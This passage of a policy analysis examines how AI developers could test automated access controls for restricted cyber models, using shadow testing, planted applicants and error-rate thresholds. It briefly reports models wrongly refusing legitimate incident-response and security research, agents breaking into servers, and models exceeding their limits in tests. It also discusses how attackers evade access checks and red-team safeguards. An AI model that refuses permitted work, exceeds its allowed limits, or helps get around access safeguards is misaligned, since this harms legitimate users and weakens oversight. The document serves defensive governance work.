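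Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and noted that the general public had no access to either model. Restricting access probably keeps many attackers away. The lack of known attempts is evidence for restricting access, but it doesn't show whether software or a person should decide who gets it.

### The figures developers would have to publish

Anyone outside the company would need at least these figures to judge its record:

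- **Users admitted:** how many people and organisations had access to each model and tier, for how long, and whether a person or software approved them.
- **Revocations:** how many users lost access, for what reasons, and how many got it back on appeal.
- **Confirmed misuse:** how many cases met a definition that the company published in advance, how many accounts and separate attackers they involved, and how many suspected cases remained unresolved.
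- **Time to detection:** how long each case lasted before someone noticed, and whether the company's own monitoring or an outsider found it.

Approximate numbers are much less useful. In April, OpenAI spoke of extending trusted access to "thousands of verified individual defenders", which could mean 2,000 people or 9,000. If the company found no misuse in a year and would have detected any that occurred, the bound would be 15 in 10,000 for the smaller number and about 3 in 10,000 for the larger. A fifth figure, the share of staged attacks that the company detected, would let outsiders estimate d.

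A rise in revocations could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. The reasons for the revocations and the results of appeals would help distinguish these. In August, a verification error at OpenAI removed access from users whom nobody had accused of anything, and a count of revocations alone would have made them look like attackers.

Confirmed misuse needs a definition because a user's intent is often unclear. WDBO, an American radio station, described a case from Anthropic's report in which a user wanted help with a grant proposal for research on changing how well chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic said the work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. If a company decides whether to count such a case only after it happens, it can truthfully report no confirmed misuse by choosing not to count it.

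Detecting one case of misuse instead of none makes a fairly small statistical difference, raising the upper bound from about 3/(nd) to about 4.7/(nd). Companies may still worry that admitting to any misuse will ruin their reputation. But a company with 10,000 users that reported one case and tested its detection rate would provide better evidence than one that reported no cases and kept its number of users secret.

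AI companies have a better reason to withhold details of individual cases than to withhold totals. An attacker who knew exactly how a company caught someone would avoid the same mistake. Totals published every few months would give away much less, and an outside auditor could check the underlying cases. Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports that could include such totals. But the blog rud.is (2026) pointed out that the August edition had no chapter or formal risk rating for hacking, even though hacking drove more of the report's changes than any other subject.

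## Testing automated decisions before they take effect

Before a developer lets a program grant access to anyone, it can run the program on real applications without acting on the results, and it can submit made-up applications that the program should refuse. It needs both tests because almost all real applicants are honest. Real applications show whether the program turns away people it should admit, but too few come from attackers to measure how often it admits people it should refuse.

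### Running the program beside the reviewers

In shadow operation, reviewers still decide every application while the program makes its own decision on each one. The developer records the program's decisions but doesn't act on them or show them to the reviewers.

If the reviewers admit, say, a small testing firm that the program would have refused, an outside examiner looks into the case, ideally without knowing which decision was the program's. She should also examine a random sample of the cases on which the reviewers and the program agreed, because otherwise she would miss any attacker who fooled both.

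A program can agree with human reviewers on nearly every applicant and still be useless. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious and the reviewers refuse exactly those 100, a program that admits everybody agrees with the reviewers 99% of the time, but it also admits every malicious applicant, a false acceptance rate of 100%. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and a program that learned from their past decisions would probably repeat those mistakes.

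Some disagreements aren't mistakes. Two sensible reviewers could easily differ on whether a Daybreak applicant would strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, one of the factors OpenAI weighs. The developer can measure how often reviewers differ by giving two of them the same files. If they agree on only 85% of files, a program that agrees with them on 85% may be doing as well as anyone could.

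The program also needs a third option for cases it can't settle. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) includes a test in which a language model decides whether an invented customer is the person named in a screening alert. The model can answer yes or no, or pass the case to a person. Some files describe relatives who share a surname and an address, and others lack so much of the customer's history that the model should pass them on. Accuracy on complete files was between 95% and 100%. A developer running a similar test would have to report the share of cases the program passed on, since a program can look very accurate by deciding only the easy ones.

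An examiner who has only the application file may be unable to tell whether access is safe, however careful she is. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a study of checks on AI agents, built 272 pairs of simulated cases. Each pair had one safe case and one harmful case, but the records available to the checker were identical. All nine procedures that relied on these records necessarily gave both cases in a pair the same result, because the inputs were the same. A monitor that received up to 20,000 new observations of each system's later behavior classified all 544 cases correctly. Because the cases were simulated, this perfect score isn't an error rate for real audits.

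Documents in an application have the same limitation. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) found no support for judging a bank statement by how plausible it looks. Comparing names and account numbers across documents can expose a careless forger, but matching details don't prove that the documents came from the bank. The study recommends getting records that the issuer has confirmed. An examiner in a shadow test should call the client or the certificate's issuer instead of rereading the applicant's PDF.

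Wrongful refusals need a different kind of follow-up, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that she was honest. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) is an interview study of people who waste telephone scammers' time. The researchers expected impostors to apply because they paid participants, so they screened the 146 applicants. They then interviewed two who had failed, to test the screening. A developer could do this on a larger scale by admitting a random sample of refused applicants to a low-risk tier and watching what they do there.

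### Planted applicants

A planted applicant is a tester who applies with false credentials or a false purpose. The developer knows that these applicants should be rejected, so the share granted access is a direct estimate of the false acceptance rate.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested them with invented applicants for years. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results for 20 such applicants for subsidised health insurance through the federal marketplace. The marketplace at first approved 19 of them for cover in 2025, and GAO dropped the other when an insurance broker stopped replying. In September 2025, 18 still had cover.

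Two of the invented people had first applied through the marketplace's website in 2024. Both failed the online identity check, as GAO expected, because it asks about a person's credit report, which invented people don't have. The marketplace then let both continue after GAO sent fictitious identity documents. A test of the online check alone would have found that it worked both times. In another case, the marketplace confirmed an applicant's income from documents that GAO had never sent.

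GAO cautions that its results don't generalise to all enrolments, and they apply even less well to AI access. The 18 subsidies cost a little over $10,000 a month in total, and a wrongful refusal could leave a sick person uninsured. A health insurance marketplace can therefore reasonably accept far more fraud than a developer controlling access to a tool for breaking into power grids.

Planted applicants can test human reviewers too. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises and applied for licences to hold dangerous radioactive material. In two cases, an official's questions during a site visit led the regulator to refuse. In the third, an official accepted the company's assurances, and GAO then got sellers to commit to several purchases that together made up a more dangerous quantity. One false acceptance in three attempts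 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the test is too small to compare the officials with a program. It did show that the outcome depended on how closely the official scrutinised the company during the visit.

Investigators later skipped the application and forged a licence. Two sellers accepted it and shipped the material, which GAO refused on delivery, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The rules didn't require sellers to check this kind of licence with the regulator. GAO recommended requiring the check, but the regulator's commissioners couldn't agree on a draft rule in March 2024, and the recommendation was still open two years later. A developer that accepts a professional certificate without checking with the issuer has the same weakness, and finding that weakness is of little use unless somebody has the power to get it fixed.

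The tester's false story must also be one that reviewers should reject. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts a 2024 test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a laboratory could rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's trade group objected that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If so, the result partly reflects how far suppliers trust MIT, which may also be a weakness, but a different one from being willing to supply a stranger.

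The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research body, planned a more informative test. According to its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, testers would vary both the customers and the DNA sequences they ordered. If two customers place the same order and only the one with a university address gets it, the tester learns how much the address counts. An AI developer could vary employers, countries and stated purposes in the same way.

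### How low the false acceptance rate has to be

These tests produce error rates, but the developer still has to decide which rates are good enough. Let B be the average benefit from admitting a legitimate user, H the average harm from admitting a malicious one, and p the malicious share of the users the program admits. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and admission does more good than harm on average only if

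p < B / (B + H)

If a malicious user does 10,000 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, admitting users does more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of them are malicious.

The share p depends on who applies as well as on the program. Let π be the malicious share of applicants, f the false acceptance rate, and t the share of legitimate applicants that the program admits. Then

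p = πf / (πf + (1 − π)t)

Suppose a million people apply, 1% of them malicious, and the program admits 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. It then admits 891,000 legitimate users and 500 malicious users, so p is about 5.6 in 10,000. The malicious users do harm worth 5,000,000B, more than five times the benefit of 891,000B, so refusing 95% of malicious applicants is not nearly enough.

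Combining the two formulas gives the highest acceptable false acceptance rate:

f < t(1 − π)B / (πH)

Here that is about 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the program meets this standard, the developer would need to test it with about 340 planted applicants and have none admitted, by the rule of three. If one were admitted, the developer would need about 530.

The table gives the highest acceptable f for different values of H and π, with t held at 90%. The number in brackets is roughly how many planted applicants the program would have to refuse without a mistake.

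| Harm from one malicious user | π = 0.1% | π = 1% | π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000B | 90% (2) | 8.9% (33) | 0.81% (370) |
| 10,000B | 9.0% (32) | 0.89% (340) | 0.081% (3,700) |
| 100,000B | 0.90% (330) | 0.089% (3,400) | 0.0081% (37,000) |

In the top left corner of the table, almost any check would be adequate, and in the bottom right, no realistic test could prove the program safe. Nobody knows with much confidence which cell describes a real programme. H is an average over many small frauds and a few possible disasters, so it depends heavily on how likely the disasters are. π can't be determined from the developer's records, because they leave out the attackers it missed. If a faster queue attracts more attackers, π will also be lower during shadow operation than after the switch.

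A developer has more control over H than over π. H should include only the harm that access adds, so it is small for a tier that gives an attacker little that public models don't already provide. If monitoring prevents half of the remaining harm, the acceptable f doubles. Wrongful refusals lower the acceptable f. If the program admitted only 45% of legitimate applicants, the acceptable f would halve, because there would be fewer good users to outweigh the bad ones.

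Passing this standard shows only that admitting people by program is better than admitting nobody. To justify replacing reviewers, the program also has to do at least as well as they do, which the developer can test by putting planted applicants into the shadow queue. Suppose it plants 400. The reviewers and the program both admit three of them, the reviewers alone admit another ten, and the program alone admits another two. If the program and the reviewers were equally good, a split of those last 12 cases at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The program is therefore probably better, admitting 1.25% of the planted applicants against the reviewers' 3.25%. But 1.25% is still above the 0.9% standard, so under these assumptions the developer shouldn't offer the tier on the basis of such checks at all.

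### Attackers who try again or choose another route

An attacker can apply more than once. If each attempt independently has a 0.9% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about an 8.6% chance of getting in. So the developer should measure f per attacker, not per application, by letting each tester keep trying for as long as a determined attacker would.

An attacker can also pick the easiest way in. Suppose testers submit 300 applications with forged passports and 40 with real passports whose owners lie about their purpose. If the program rejects all the forgeries but accepts 20 of the others, the combined acceptance rate is about 6%, but an attacker who learns of the second route has a 50% chance of getting in. Ansari similarly treats ratings of governance mechanisms as claims about a particular kind of adversary. A developer should test each route separately, which would take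 1,700 test applicants for five routes at 340 each.

Those applicants must also differ from one another. A program that checks documents by fixed rules will treat the same forgery the same way every time, so submitting it 340 times reveals no more than submitting it once.

Planting this many test applicants is feasible for a tier that individuals can join with a document and a security key, but close to impossible for the top tiers. An invented penetration-testing firm would need a registration at least a year old, certified staff and a client willing to vouch for it. GAO created only three companies for its nuclear test. Planted applicants can therefore provide strong statistical evidence about low tiers, where mistakes do less harm, but in high tiers they can only provide examples of weaknesses.

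### What testers and developers have published

Identity products are already tested, but most tests cover only a single part. NIST tests face software and accredits private laboratories that test products for their makers. In a typical test of liveness detection, laboratory staff hold printed photos, screens and masks up to the camera and count how many the product accepts. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for such tests, calls for separate results for each type of attack.

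A good laboratory result is a reason to choose one supplier over another, but it doesn't cover the steps around the product, such as a support agent accepting a scanned document after the check has failed. Both online applicants in GAO's insurance test got through at a similar step.

In April, OpenAI wrote in a post that it needed more automated ways to "validate trustworthy users and use cases". It gave no error rates for its identity check, either in the post or on its help pages. A published test would have to cover use cases as well as identity, by including test applicants who give their real names but lie about what they want the model for.

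### Who could check the results

A developer that tests its own access program chooses the testers, the routes they try and the definition of success, and it wants the program to pass. EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) recommends that the US government support the development of end-to-end tests of DNA suppliers by trusted third parties. The case for third-party tests of AI access programs is much the same.

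Government bodies have a practical advantage in running these tests, which require convincing false documents. GAO made its own from publicly available materials, whereas a private company that forged a passport would probably be committing a crime. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested Anthropic's safeguards, and they could arrange tests of access decisions too. The US centre's independence is limited because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

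Private auditors could examine the parts that don't require forgery. They would need both the refused and the approved applications, the program's original logs, and the right to plant applicants without warning the team that runs it. They should also be able to publish the totals without the developer's approval.

An audit also needs a standard to check against. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish frameworks that describe how they manage serious risks, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.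 Many companies promised only that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate".

Some of those frameworks have changed since, and low scores are unsurprising in a young field. But promises that vague are hard to violate. If a framework stated that software would grant a tier only while f stayed below 0.9% on every tested route, an auditor could check whether the company had complied. Legal penalties could also discourage companies from making such precise promises, so a law would probably have to require them.

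### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer that wants to stop novices from using its AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

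In this method, testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each success takes. The calculation includes identity checks because they make bans harder to evade. Instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds the time a second team needed to get around the identity check and open a new account. Experts adjust this added time for illegal methods the second team couldn't try, such as using a stolen passport. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would give up before spending the total time, and compares the remaining risk with the risk if it had never released the assistant.

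A case for automated access could use the same structure. Its main claim might be that letting software grant a certain tier of access adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, and the claims in the table would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tier adds little to what attackers can already do | Tests of the model with that tier's settings | A stronger model or looser settings |
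| Few attackers get in | Planted applicants on every known route | A route nobody tested |
| Most legitimate applicants get in | Shadow operation and follow-up of refused applicants | A change in who applies |
| Monitoring stops most attackers who get in | Staged misuse from approved accounts | Attackers who behave like ordinary customers |
| Reviewers can take over again quickly | Practice drills | The reviewers have moved to other jobs |

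Putting the claims together makes it easier to see how much each piece of evidence has to prove. If the first claim is strong, H is low and the second claim can be weaker. If nobody has tested the fourth claim, the developer has to assume that monitoring prevents nothing, so f must be lower.

Clymer and colleagues also specify how to make the tests reliable. The developer pays testers large sums for getting past the safeguards, hires no one who owns shares in the company, and gives testers at least the resources a real attacker would have. Apart from routine fixes, it doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, because the safeguards could then become good at stopping only those testers. For the same reason, a developer that tuned its access program on one set of planted applicants would need a new set to measure f.

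Their example depends on having time to react. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation the safeguards failed completely, but the risk took three months to cross the limit because a novice needs weeks or months to cause the harm. The researchers define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They leave faster threats as an open problem and call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

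Many attackers who want a restricted hacking tool are experienced and quick. A criminal can use a working exploit on the day the model writes it, so a promise to act within a month would offer little protection for Daybreak Red. The developer would have to show that it could detect misuse and cut off access within hours, or keep out so many attackers that it rarely needed to.

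## The costs of loosening too early and too late

Even a few hours' delay in granting access can be too long. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, who looks for software flaws as a hobby, found a severe one through Daybreak Blue, which he said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He gave GPT‑5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others as bad or worse. Two hours later he had found a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers issued a patch.

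A reviewer who ranked applicants by how much critical software they maintained would probably have rejected Justicz, and the flaw might still be there. But an attacker who could show a driver's licence could have run the same search and kept the result secret.

### What a wrong admission costs

If monitoring catches an attacker, the developer can close his account but can't delete the exploits he has already copied. Of the 948 Linux kernel flaws that GPT‑6 Cyber helped to exploit, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. An attacker with the same exploits could use them on any unpatched server, even after losing his account.

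These models also work fast. The security company SpecterOps, an early customer that OpenAI quoted in August, said that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. An attacker could work as fast, which would leave the developer less than a day to notice.

Automation can also repeat a small mistake many times, including one in a default setting. With earlier models, a request to OpenAI's programming interface that didn't specify a Daybreak tier got the highest one available to that customer. A company that switched on Daybreak Red for a project and then forgot about it could have sent every request from that project with reduced refusals. Starting with GPT‑6.1 Terra, a request without a specified tier gets standard safeguards, according to OpenAI. An honest customer who wants a higher tier only has to specify it.

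Fixed rules help people who sell accounts. A seller who knows the requirements for Daybreak Blue can recruit someone with a genuine document, buy the plan and the security key, and sell the account once OpenAI approves it. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. A criminal who expected to earn more than that from an exploit could pay a seller well above the subscription price. Keeping the rules secret would help only for a while, because sellers can learn them by applying.

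In August, OpenAI began allowing partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to build its models into security products and managed services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This helps firms that couldn't run the models themselves, but OpenAI then has to rely partly on its partners to notice when one of their customers is dishonest.

Commercial pressure makes all of these mistakes more likely. OpenAI said in November that it wanted to "dramatically expand Daybreak". A high count of admitted users looks good in an announcement, even if it includes undetected attackers, and a team with a target for admissions can meet it by weakening a check. Counting repaired flaws would be better than counting users, and OpenAI already publishes some such figures, but these measure only benefits. The team would also need a target for how many attackers,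 planted as a test, its checks refuse.

### What a wrong refusal costs

After agents run by OpenAI broke into its servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyze the attackers' code with advanced closed models. The safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack, so the company instead used open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

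The open-weight models limited the damage from those refusals. Still, a company under attack shouldn't have to look for a different model, and Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access both cover incident response. A developer could avoid much of this harm by encouraging companies to get approval before they need it.

Approved users can still have their requests refused. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, then available only to vetted customers, completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, and researchers complained that it kept refusing their requests. Its successor, which came three months later, completed 95.0%. Some of those researchers therefore had to wait three months, even though OpenAI had already decided to trust them.

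Small organisations usually wait longest. At the end of April, OpenAI promised to extend its cyber programme to hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. But in June it limited an improved version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to about 30 partners, the newsletter CyberMaterial reported. OpenAI later committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The subsidy lowers the price, but a school district with no security staff also needs someone to run the model and fix the flaws it finds.

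Refused users may move permanently to open-weight models, and a developer can't monitor what they do there. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of such models running on internet-connected computers. They found hundreds with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

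This shows that people use open-weight models without safeguards, but not that they do so because of access restrictions. The researchers published their findings in January, before OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber.

### How long a restriction stays useful

A restriction protects people only while attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. In July 2026, the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap applied to GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, an open model would match it between March and June 2027.

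That estimate is probably too early for the hardest tasks. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that outperformed GLM‑5.2, another Chinese open model. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks and couldn't complete the hardest stages of a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Developers restrict their best models mainly because of tasks like these. However, Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from doing the offensive tasks it could do.

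Cost has the opposite effect. Open models are much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes, so an attacker can afford more attempts. If a cheap model succeeds in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, seven attempts give it about a 52% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.52

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may get stuck at the same step every time. But the security company XBOW has seen cheaper models overtake expensive ones in this way. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that the approach hadn't worked six months earlier, when an open model would get lost during a long task.

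A supporter of early loosening might argue that if a restriction will be worthless in six months, the developer may as well lift it now. A simple model shows the problem with this. Let h be the harm that looser access would add each month, b the benefit to defenders each month, G the month in which open models catch up, and t the current month. If open models then make the restriction pointless, its remaining value is

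(h − b) × (G − t)

Suppose h is 5, b is 3 and G is 6. The restriction is worth 12 at the start and 4 after four months, but lifting it then would still do more harm than good in each of the remaining two months. If b were 6, the restriction would do more harm than good from the first day. A shorter gap makes the decision less important, but the restriction is still worth keeping only if h is greater than b.

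In practice, h is probably highest just after release, when a new model can find flaws that nobody has repaired. Justicz expected the biggest opportunities in code that no one had yet examined with a powerful model. Defenders can use the same period to repair those flaws, and their repairs still work after open models catch up. A short gap is therefore a strong reason to admit trustworthy defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to admit people the developer can't tell apart from attackers.

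It is also a reason to give each restriction a review date. A developer could test the best open models every three months on the tasks it restricts, and lift the restriction on any task those models complete about as reliably and cheaply as its own model.

### What OpenAI did after April

OpenAI was expanding the programme when it announced its aim to automate access decisions, but it has since tightened some conditions. The table lists the main changes in 2026. The information on the wider release of GPT‑5.6 Cyber comes from UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, which relayed a Channel NewsAsia report.

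| Date | Wider access | Tighter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Programme begins, with automated identity checks for individuals | More permissive models by invitation only |
| 14 April | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for vetted users only |
| 7 May | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber preview for defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger sign-in for the most permissive models from 1 June |
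| 10 August | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber introduced for Daybreak Red | Hardware keys for all individual accounts, with a final deadline of 1 October |
| 5 November | GPT‑5.6 Cyber opened to all Red organisations | GPT‑6 Cyber for selected Red organisations, with extra conditions |

By late November, what an approved user could do depended heavily on the model, as OpenAI's overview of Daybreak shows.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
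|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra, GPT‑6.2 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval |

A Blue user who switched from GPT‑6 Sol to GPT‑6.1 Sol therefore got a newer model but lost the reduced refusals. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište*, a Bosnian news report from November, said OpenAI was extending Blue access to GPT‑6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI said it was still working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue customers.

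These changes can be read as automating access while tightening the requirements for it. Software checks individuals' documents and keys, and the most dangerous models have extra conditions. OpenAI had planned for both. In the same April post, it said that models trained to be more permissive would need "more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". It rated GPT‑6 Cyber "Critical" for security risk, the highest level on its own scale, and had rated GPT‑5.6 Cyber "High". A stricter rule for a more dangerous model is consistent with the April aim.

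On the opposing reading, OpenAI has steadily loosened access and kept back only its newest models. It opened GPT‑5.6 Cyber to every Red organisation less than three months after introducing it. International Business Times reported that OpenAI also planned to offer GPT‑6 Cyber to all approved Red customers within weeks. GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT‑5.6 Cyber. On this reading, each restriction lasts a few months, and the typical Red customer ends up with a much more powerful tool than the one OpenAI considered risky in spring.

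The second reading is better for judging danger, because the damage an attacker can do depends on what the model will do for him, not on whether OpenAI has a stronger one in reserve. The first is better for judging whether OpenAI has handed the hardest decisions to software. There is little sign that it has. Since April it has added more checks that software can carry out, but it hasn't said that software alone approves anyone for Red.

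In May, OpenAI said it expected to broaden access as verification of people and organisations, limits on approved use, and monitoring for misuse improved. It has since published some evidence on the limits. In tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6 Cyber. These tests measure accidents by the model, not misuse by an attacker who sets the limits himself. OpenAI has also described new controls for verification and monitoring, but has not published how often they fail.

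### Switching in stages

A developer could hand decisions over to software gradually, starting with those that a person can easily reverse and that do little harm if the software gets them wrong.

Temporary suspension is a good decision to automate first. A researcher whose reduced refusals are wrongly paused for an hour loses an hour of work, but an attacker who keeps them for that hour might finish an exploit. OpenAI's software already withdraws access over a missing security key. It could also suspend access when it detects signs of serious misuse, with a person reviewing each suspension within a day.

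Automated checks could grant access to low-risk tiers next, once tests with planted applicants and staged misuse had shown that the checks were good enough. Daybreak Blue is already close to this stage for individuals, but OpenAI hasn't published such tests. People should keep approving access to the top tier, where mistakes do the most harm and realistic test applicants are hardest to create. Anthropic does this for new Specialized Access applications, while OpenAI doesn't say who gives the separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber.

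The developer could also cap how many people software may admit each day. Suppose the cap is 50 and a faulty rule goes unnoticed for 30 days. The developer would then have to recheck at most 1,500 users. Without a cap, a gang that found the fault could get thousands of accounts approved in a weekend. But a cap also lets attackers fill the queue with fake applications and make honest people wait. OpenAI's June limit of about 30 partners was a similar cap, but it was applied by people instead of software. A cap on automated approvals that rises as test results improve is still a proposal.

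Software should be allowed to approve access to each more capable model only after evidence shows that this is safe for that model. OpenAI does something similar when it keeps standard safeguards on its newest models for Blue users, but it hasn't said what evidence would lead it to loosen them.

The developer should also decide in advance what would bring human reviewers back. After a failure, its managers would have to choose between pausing a popular programme and explaining why this case was an exception, and a rule written earlier makes the second choice harder. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak lists no such events. They could include:

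- a confirmed attacker whom the software approved;
- too many planted applicants admitted in one month;
- a breach or a serious fault at the company that checks identities;
- a new model that can complete attacks its predecessor couldn't.

The second of these needs a number. Suppose the highest acceptable false acceptance rate is 0.9% and the developer sends in 100 different planted applicants each month. If the software is at that limit, it will admit four or more of them in about 1.3% of months. If an attacker finds a weakness and the rate rises to 5%, it will admit four or more in about 74% of months. Four would therefore be a reasonable trigger, since software at the limit would cause a false alarm only about once every six years. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, so the developer should also add up the results over a longer period.

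When an event occurs, software should stop admitting new users until reviewers have found the cause. Existing users could keep their access unless there is evidence against them, which would avoid a repeat of OpenAI's August cut-off. The software should have to pass a new round of tests before it admits new users again, since a month without another failure proves little.

Refused users also need a person who can overrule the software. OpenAI's support staff can't do this after a failed identity check. An appeals reviewer would need new evidence, such as a call to the applicant's employer at a number the reviewer finds independently. The developer could let the reviewer restore a tier the user had before but not grant a higher one, so that people would have less reason to deceive her. If she overturned many decisions for the same reason, the developer would know which rule to correct.

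### Who should decide

The developer has the best information for deciding individual cases, since it can see an account's activity within seconds, and it can suspend the account without asking anyone. It is less well placed to decide when software is good enough to replace its reviewers, because replacing them saves it money and brings in customers. It might also keep a restriction too long, since scarce access makes its products more valuable to the firms that have it.

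Governments know more about foreign attackers than any company does, and they can answer to voters for their decisions. But they have conflicts of interest too. Many use hacking tools themselves. In March, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. An administration that controls who gets a restricted model could use that power in a similar dispute. The June suspension of Fable 5 also shows how abruptly a government order can cut off users in other countries.

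Governments can help without deciding who gets access. In April, OpenAI gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to AISI so that they could test its capabilities and safeguards. Governments should probably keep the power to suspend a model in an emergency, but with a time limit and a duty to publish their reasons.

An independent body would be best placed to decide when software may take over from people in approving access to a tier. It would be slow, but a developer might ask to automate a tier only a few times a year, so delays would matter much less than they would for individual applications. The body could set the highest acceptable error rate, check the test results, and decide when automated approvals may resume after a failure. It would need funding that doesn't depend on the companies it judges, and access to both refused and approved applications.

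No such body exists yet. Until one does, a developer could publish the error limit and the triggers for each tier before its software approves anyone, so that outsiders would notice if the developer later relaxed them to keep the programme open.
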